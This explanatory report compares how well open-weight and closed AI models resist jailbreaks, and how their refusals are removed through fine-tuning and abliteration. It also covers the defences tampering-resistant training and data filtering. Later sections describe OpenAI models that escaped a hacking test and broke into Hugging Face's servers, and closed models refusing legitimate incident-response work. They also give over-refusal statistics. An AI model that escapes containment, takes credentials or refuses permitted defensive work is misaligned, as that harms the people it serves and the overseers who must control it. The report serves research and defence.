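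R1 went through both kinds of training. When the models were run from their published weights and jailbroken, R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often as V3, which shares its base model. This is consistent with reasoning training having weakened R1's guardrails, but the two models' post-training also differed in other ways. OpenAI's o1 and gpt-oss are also reasoning models, yet they resisted jailbreaks far better. Reasoning training creates a safety problem that some developers have done much more than others to fix.

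Researchers still disagree on whether making reasoning models safer reduces their accuracy. Yong and Bach mixed just 50 safety examples into a small model's reasoning training, and the model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests with no loss of accuracy. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that a model's GPQA score went from 49.2% to 49.7% after reinforcement learning for safety, but fell to 47.5% when the model was instead given supervised training on the STAR-1 safety dataset.

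Over-refusal may be the more serious drawback. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), training a distilled R1 model on STAR-1 raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 36.4%, and another method raised them to 41.2%. Both versions refused every harmful request stated outright, but were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful goal from fragments. Yong and Bach also drew their 50 examples from STAR-1, but their main tests did not cover over-refusal, so it is unclear whether training on so few examples avoids this problem.

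### Distillation

Distillation can't explain R1's own failures, because R1 was the teacher model. It may help explain the failures of the smaller models named after R1, which DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety training for these smaller models, although R1 had received some.

In their aiXamine study, Deniz and colleagues blame a particular kind of distillation. Training is off-policy when the smaller model, the student, learns only from text that the teacher has written. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek later used for V4, instead corrects the student's own answers. The off-policy method minimises this quantity for each token:

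loss = −log p(teacher's token)

The loss is 0.11 when the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 90%, and 0.01 at 99%, so training rewards near-certainty about the teacher's exact wording. Deniz and colleagues argue that this makes the student overconfident, so a small change in the input can flip its answer. The student also isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

The main evidence is a comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the R1 model distilled into the same architecture. Llama scored 56.9 out of 100 for adversarial robustness, and the distilled model scored 2.6. The R1 version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 7.9. A different method, which kept the on-policy correction, lowered robustness moderately in Llama and raised it in Qwen.

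This score measures accuracy on language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, after somebody has altered the wording to mislead the model. It does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. In the same Llama pair, the distilled model was less safe than the original, but its refusals did not collapse. It scored 43.9 on jailbreaks, compared with 55.4 for the original, and 73.4 on ordinary safety tests, compared with 96.6.

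Even the collapse in robustness may partly reflect how the model was tested. The tasks have two or three possible answers, so guessing would score about 47. A score of 2.6 suggests that the distilled model often gave no usable answer, perhaps because the study's limit of 2,048 tokens cut off its reasoning.

The two models may also have different starting points. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B both with and without post-training, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives the distilled model's origin as "Llama-3.1-8B", Meta's name for the version without post-training. The model Deniz and colleagues compared it with was probably the post-trained version, given its high safety score. If so, part of the difference comes from Meta's post-training, which the distilled model never had.

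Distilling from R1 can evidently weaken a model's guardrails, but it doesn't always. The R1 model distilled into Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 for robustness and 59.4 for jailbreaks, both higher than the original Llama.

### Political refusals and other refusals

Chinese developers have trained some refusals very thoroughly. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan of Stanford and Xu of Princeton asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. The table gives the share of questions refused when asked in Chinese.

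| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–3% |

DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu tested other explanations. If the refusals came from censored Chinese text in the training data, they should depend heavily on the language of the question. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. If the cause were weaker technology or different customers, the Chinese models should also have refused more of the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap was smaller on those questions. ChatGLM, which refused least among the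 Chinese models, was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect.

The researchers caution that none of this proves regulation caused the refusals. They also reached the models through APIs, so filters may have produced some of the refusals. But political training seems to have shaped the answers R1 did give. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 sometimes based its answers on Chinese policies when the question had not mentioned China.

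The written rules explain only part of this pattern. They set the same refusal target for political violations and discrimination, yet R1 refused political questions far more often than discriminatory ones in China Unicom's tests. Enforcement explains the difference better, since Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that the regulator's audit teams focused strongly on politically sensitive questions. The rules set no pass mark for malware or biological weapons, so developers have less regulatory incentive to make their models refuse those requests well.

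The evidence that Chinese models are looser on weapons is weaker than the evidence that they are strict on politics. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2, for instance, compare the model's weights alone with American services that add filters. All Chinese developers work under the same rules, so the rules can't explain why some of their models resist jailbreaks much better than others.

### Differences within one country and one company

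Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B resisted jailbreaks far better than R1 in DeepSeek's own tests, although both are Chinese open-weight models. Alibaba's later models also did much better than its earlier ones in Holistic AI's tests, while China's rules changed little.

Google's Gemma models allow an even closer comparison. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks succeeded 33% of the time against Gemma 2 27B, 52% against Gemma 3 27B and 26% against Gemma 4 31B. All three are open-weight models of similar size from the same American company, yet their rates differed by as much as 26 points. Training is the most likely reason. Newer models are not always safer, since jailbreaks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against the older Gemma 2.

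Size does matter for very small models. The Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters failed 46% and 37% of the time, while the 4-billion version failed 1.4%. The drop is so sudden that something other than refusal training may contribute to the larger models' near-perfect scores.

Two developers had both open and closed models in the same tests, which allows a rough check of whether openness explains the differences. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded.

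| Developer | Open-weight model | Success rate | Closed model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | GPT-5 mini | 9.8% |
| Google, 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 52.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.3% |
| Google, later models | Gemma 4 31B | 26.4% | Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7% |

The open and closed models in each pair are less than four points apart, even though the closed ones were tested with whatever filters their developers apply. The differences between companies are much larger. There are only a few pairs, and the jailbreaks covered general harms. In biology, where filters block far more, the open models would probably have looked worse by comparison. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that releasing the weights in itself means weak refusals.

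Filters can also distort comparisons between developers. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers believed that OpenAI's check for policy violations was important in protecting o3-mini. DeepSeek's own filter made an even bigger difference to R1 under jailbreaks, so a filter alone could produce a tenfold gap between two copies of the same model.

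### Fewer refusals as a service to builders

Some of Cisco's readers objected that a model with few guardrails isn't defective. One wrote that many application developers may prefer fewer guardrails in a model they build on, and another called the lack of blocking a feature. A company that builds a product knows its users better than the model's developer does, and can add a filter suited to them. It can't easily serve a hospital or a security team with a model that refuses legitimate questions. The jump in over-refusal after safety training shows that such refusals are a real concern. Mistral, which is open about its model's lack of moderation, seems to have chosen to release it with few guardrails.

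But the argument doesn't explain DeepSeek's behavior well. A model designed to leave decisions to builders should comply with direct requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused them but complied when given a recycled jailbreak, so its refusals restrict builders while giving them little protection.

Builders also don't want an agent that is as easy to hijack as R1-0528 was in CAISI's tests. Most of them don't benefit from political refusals either. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

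A deliberate choice by Z.AI is a more plausible explanation for GLM-5.2's willingness to work on exploits, since defenders need that help. But Z.AI may simply not have trained the model against such work, and testing the finished model can't show which explanation is right.

### How much each cause explains

Developers' choices about post-training, including neglect as well as deliberate permissiveness, probably account for most of the variation among open-weight models tested without filters. Openness matters mainly because the developer's filter isn't released with the weights. Its absence can make an enormous difference to a model like R1 and very little to one that already refuses well. Test design can widen, shrink or reverse a gap, especially when only one model has a filter or when the attack can't adapt. After accounting for these factors, there is little evidence that a model's country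 of origin affects its resistance to jailbreaks, though there is good evidence that it affects political refusals.

Even complete data would not give a single way to express this in percentages. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time against one model and 20% against a better-trained one, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers from either. Comparing the first model without the filter to the second with it gives a gap of 78 percentage points (80% − 2%).

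| Order of changes | Due to training | Due to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Better training first, then the filter | 60 points (80% → 20%) | 18 points (20% → 2%) |
| Filter first, then better training | 6 points (8% → 2%) | 72 points (80% → 8%) |

Training explains 77% of the gap in the first row and 8% in the second, and neither order is more correct. Averaging the two gives 42%, but using the average is only a convention. For real models, most of the numbers are also missing, because outsiders can't test o1 or Claude without any filters their developers apply.

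An experiment could measure the separate effects of reasoning training, safety training and filters. Researchers would train four versions of one base model: one with reasoning training, one with safety training, one with both and one with neither. They would test each version with and without the same filter, using attacks that adapt to the target, and check the grader's errors for every version. To study the effect of Chinese rules, they could add two versions trained on equal numbers of safety examples, one set covering the 31 official risks and the other covering malware and weapons. Judging by Huang and colleagues' ten-minute run, the safety training would take little time compared with the rest of the experiment.

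The resulting shares would apply only to that base model, filter and set of attacks. To explain R1 itself, DeepSeek would have to measure refusals in the intermediate versions it saved during training. It has already published coding scores for those versions.

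## What refusals are worth once the weights are on the user's own machine

Most of the tests so far measured models as their developers released them, but anyone who downloads a model can alter its weights. A determined attacker with suitable hardware can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, Chinese or American, so it makes no difference to that attacker whose refusals were stronger to begin with. The difference is much more likely to matter for people who run the models unaltered.

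### Removing refusals from any model

Murphy and colleagues, of FAR.AI, tested the argument in February 2025, three days after Cisco published its results on R1. They fine-tuned four models, training the finished models further on chosen examples, some of them harmful. One was the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, each the strongest closed model its developer let customers fine-tune.

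Before fine-tuning, all four models refused nearly every request in the StrongREJECT benchmark, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four had harmfulness scores over 80% and refused very little. The researchers tried more than 30 versions of the attack and found no kind of request that the altered R1 model reliably refused. It answered seven times even for the request it refused most often.

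R1 seemed somewhat weaker than the other models against a dozen ordinary jailbreaks, especially on crimes such as fraud and hacking, but that difference hardly mattered once the researchers had fine-tuned the models.

The result matters less for the closed models. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o never receives the altered weights, so OpenAI can still check the model's answers or close the account. Murphy and colleagues point out that even a simple output filter would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models, but an attacker who downloads a model can choose not to run one.

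Another FAR.AI team measured how much danger the refusals were holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and estimated:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge score × compliance rate

The knowledge score is the share of correct answers to harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. The altered models complied with up to 95%, and their knowledge scores barely changed.

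The largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, scored about 85% for knowledge of biology. Raising its compliance from 5% to 95% would raise the product of knowledge and compliance from 0.04 to 0.81. The smallest, with one billion parameters, scored about 55%, so the same change would raise its product from 0.03 to 0.52. Refusals block access to more knowledge in a larger model, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. But the measure overstates what weak models know. Random guessing earns a knowledge score of 25%, so a model that knew nothing and complied with every request would still score 0.25.

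Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at other things. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and larger models lost less. Abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing, had no noticeable effect on quality.

### Abliteration across 24 models

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) made the widest comparison in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, applying one abliteration method to 24 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wants models for authorised hacking tests. The table groups their results by the developer's country.

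| Country | Models | Highly susceptible | Partly susceptible | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| China | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Guardrails look easier to remove from the American models than from the Chinese ones, but chance could explain the difference. If country made no difference, at least eight of the 12 highly susceptible models would be American about one time in five. Several of the American models are also very small.

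Model size was also a poor predictor of how much refusal rates fell. The rate fell by 39 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but by only one point for the larger Qwen3-14B. The best predictor was the type of safety training. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3, tended to show the largest drops.

"Resistant" refers only to results from this method, which aimed to remove refusals about hacking and keep the rest. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from the resistant models, including Mistral's, although those tools remove them on every subject.

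The experiment took about 600 processor-hours. At $4 an hour, that is $2,400, or an average of $100 per model, though the largest cost more. The models lost almost no general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 percentage points and no other model lost more than 0.6.

These figures probably make removal look more complete than it was. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, a method that Souly and colleagues had found to exaggerate success. The results also depended on the questions. The refusal rate of Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 100% to 7% on the hacking requests in the company's own test, but only from 88% to 51% on requests from public benchmarks. The altered model complied most readily with requests similar to those used to alter it.

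Abliteration can also change behavior that has nothing to do with refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested original and abliterated versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model by having them predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall. None of the models refused the task. Across 21,600 predictions, the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen seven points more often. Gemma became slightly less confident in its stated estimates, while Qwen became more confident.

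Both altered copies came from the same outside author, so the effects may reflect that author's work rather than abliteration in general. The Gemma copy also included an outdated formatting file that garbled the instructions until Fafuła replaced it. Businesses have good reason to avoid such copies, even if a criminal would put up with them.

### Who still depends on the original refusals

Anyone who uses an open-weight model through a host depends on its original refusals, because a customer can't alter weights on somebody else's server. Many people use models this way. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. These figures exclude people who run models privately, so they don't show what share of those people alter the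 weights.

A host can add a filter, but a product that runs the weights without one has whatever weaknesses the model has. In Agarwal's audit, for example, Kimi K3 answered about one unsafe request in seven.

Semafor reports that China expert Samm Sacks argues safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. This is right about data but only partly right about refusals, because a model's weak refusals are passed on to users unless the operator makes up for them.

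Removing refusals well takes some skill, but that is a weak obstacle because one person can do it and publish the result for everyone else. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that versions of leading models with their refusals removed are already available to download. Hardware is a stronger obstacle. Dombrowski and colleagues could not run their standard tools on the largest Llama with eight high-end processors, and had to fine-tune a compressed version instead. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as that Llama. But an attacker can rent processors, and a single operator can host a stripped model for people who lack the hardware.

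Tech Against Terrorism's pilot gives a rough idea of how much refusals achieve against someone who makes no technical effort. It put direct requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, which complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose. Compliance rose to 42% when the same requests came from someone claiming to be a researcher. The testers had downloaded two of the 27 models already stripped of their guardrails. These complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

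Refusals therefore stop most people who admit what they want, but far fewer of those who lie about it. The 17% and 42% are averages over all the models, including the two stripped ones, and results differed widely between developers. A persistent user might get more than these figures suggest, because the testers sent each request once, used no jailbreaks and never followed up. Refusals also varied by topic, with models refusing about 80% of requests about explosives but complying with around two-thirds of those about operational security and planning by AI agents.

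The model fully refused in 57% of cases. In another 15%, it warned that the request was dangerous and then answered anyway. A grader looking for refusal phrases could easily have counted those responses as safe.

This is the best evidence that the original refusals matter even when stripped copies exist. A developer's training determines whether would-be attackers get help from whichever chatbot they already have, though the difference between 17% and 100% would be irrelevant if they all used stripped models. The pilot does not show how many would use each kind of model, and it covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list.

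Businesses often fine-tune a model on harmless examples of their own work, which can also weaken its refusals by accident. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on the same public set of ordinary instructions caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. One model family from each country is too few to rank the countries, but the result shows that two models can react very differently to the same fine-tuning, and testing them as released would not reveal this.

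Hijacking is the strongest reason for someone who holds the weights to care about a model's default behavior, because a model as easy to hijack as R1-0528 endangers its own user. Abliteration removes refusals, so it wouldn't stop an agent from obeying the wrong person.

Owners can limit the damage without changing the model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. For example, if an agent can't send email, an attacker who hijacks it can't use it to email out passwords, but its owner can't use it to send email either.

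### What a developer can't recall and a host can still fix

A downloaded model works without contacting the developer, who has no list of the copies and cannot delete or change them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users choose whether to install it. Someone who wants protection from hijacking will probably install it, while someone who uses the model to write malware will keep the old copy. New versions are therefore much better at fixing flaws that harm the user than flaws that help the user harm other people.

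A host can update its filters, stop customers from writing the start of the model's answer, ban an abusive customer or replace the model, as DeepSeek planned to do with V4 Pro. These measures don't affect private copies, and a host might not use them. A public jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro when FAR.AI tried it on DeepSeek's own service.

Closed developers can also cut off access to a model. After some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable of them and restricted researchers' access to it, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have withdrawn only its own copy.

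Developers therefore have their last chance to prevent irreversible harm before they release the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* discusses staged release, for example, as an unsolved research problem. Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a simple version of staged release. A developer that finds a serious flaw while it still controls access can withhold the weights.

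### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's experience shows the harm of refusing too much. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. By its account, the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model privately kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

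That first account did not name the models that had failed, and Hugging Face did not yet know what had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models were responsible for the attack. In a technical report on July 27, Hugging Face said it had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports.

The defenders' problem was that the closed American models available to them had stricter guardrails than the attacking models, which were also American. OpenAI was running the attacking models in a test of hacking ability, with their refusals of such work reduced, according to the security training organisation SANS. They escaped from the test environment and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers.

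Open weights explain Hugging Face's choice of GLM-5.2 better than the model's Chinese origin does, though the choice is often told as a story about China. Hugging Face needed a capable model that no outside provider could block, and its accounts do not describe trying an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss. It also did not need to remove refusals from GLM-5.2, which fits CAISI's finding that the model never refused to work on exploits. The same permissiveness would have been useful to a human attacker.

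Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when people value them, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed requests from a real cyber-defence competition and found that saying the work was authorised did not reliably reduce refusals, and might even increase them. A model can't check this claim, and an attacker can make it too. Some providers give security researchers special access, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get than those who work on defence.

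### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers are trying to make refusals survive changes to the weights. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates a harmful fine-tuning run during training, measures how harmful the altered model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this hundreds of times while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

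Another method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It compares two directions in which training could move the weights:

similarity = (h · u) / (|h| × |u|)

Here h is the direction that would make the model better at harmful answers and u is the direction that would make it better at useful ones. The result is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. SEAM pushes the value toward −1, so that an attacker who trains the model on harmful answers also makes it worse at everything else.

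Both methods assume the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried abliteration instead. The table shows their results, in percentages, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and AdvBench, along with the model's MMLU score before the attack.

| Protection | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, abliterated | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, abliterated | MMLU |
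|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 85 | 5 | 97 | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 0 | 96 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 4 | 62 | 47.4 |

SEAM made almost no difference on AdvBench. TAR did better, but it cut the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. No developer is likely to accept that loss in a flagship model.

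The test favoured the attacker, who made 96 altered versions of each model and succeeded if any of them answered. With a single version chosen in advance, the BeaverTails rate was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. However, in another of the paper's tests on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time.

Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training. The best combination, with TAR, still gave harmful answers 43% of the time after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration. They conclude that a model which keeps its harmful knowledge will remain vulnerable, however well a developer protects its refusals.

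### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids that problem because the model has less knowledge for an attacker to extract. Researchers at EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested how well this works by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

Their filter first searches each document for terms common in research relevant to biological weapons. More than 90% of the documents had fewer than two such terms, and the filter kept them. The simpler version of the filter deletes the rest, while the more precise version uses a small classifier to keep those that look harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

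The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted relearning this material after 10,000 steps, although attackers can usually undo protections added after training within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, so a business that customised such a model would be unlikely to weaken this protection by accident.

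The attack's ten thousand steps took 17 hours on two processors, or about $136 at $4 an hour per processor. An attack on a larger model would cost more. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of a million dollars when it tested gpt-oss, and this experiment is not evidence about an attacker with that much money.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers point out that anyone able to find the passage could also read it without a model, though a model may still help a novice understand it.

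Teaching the filtered models false information about the dangerous subjects worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised their scores on the test.

Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Making a pathogen more dangerous takes specialist knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Writing a convincing phishing email takes mostly ordinary writing skill, which no developer would remove. Hacking falls in between, because much of it depends on general programming ability.

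Newer methods aim to preserve more of the useful text or make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. To make a billion-parameter model trained this way match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as when filtering was used alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse on other text, but this trade-off improved as models grew. The models were still much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2,800 times as many parameters.

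### Which developers filter

Most leading laboratories already filter their training data in some basic way, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filter worked.

Halving several biology datasets seems to have made little difference to gpt-oss. This doesn't necessarily contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter flagged, because a model may be able to learn most of what a large biology dataset contains from half of it.

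The newest American example is Beam, from Reflection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for later models. Reflection also trained a separate model on safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final version. DeepSeek's report on V4 does not mention such a step. This training should improve Beam's refusals, but an attacker can try to remove them, and the filters the report describes would not keep the model from learning about weapons.

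Among Chinese developers, Moonshot has made the clearest claim of this kind, about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because the weights are public, outsiders can check how much protection removing hacking-related data gives. They could fine-tune K3.1 Pro and the earlier K3 on the same hacking material and compare how much each improves.
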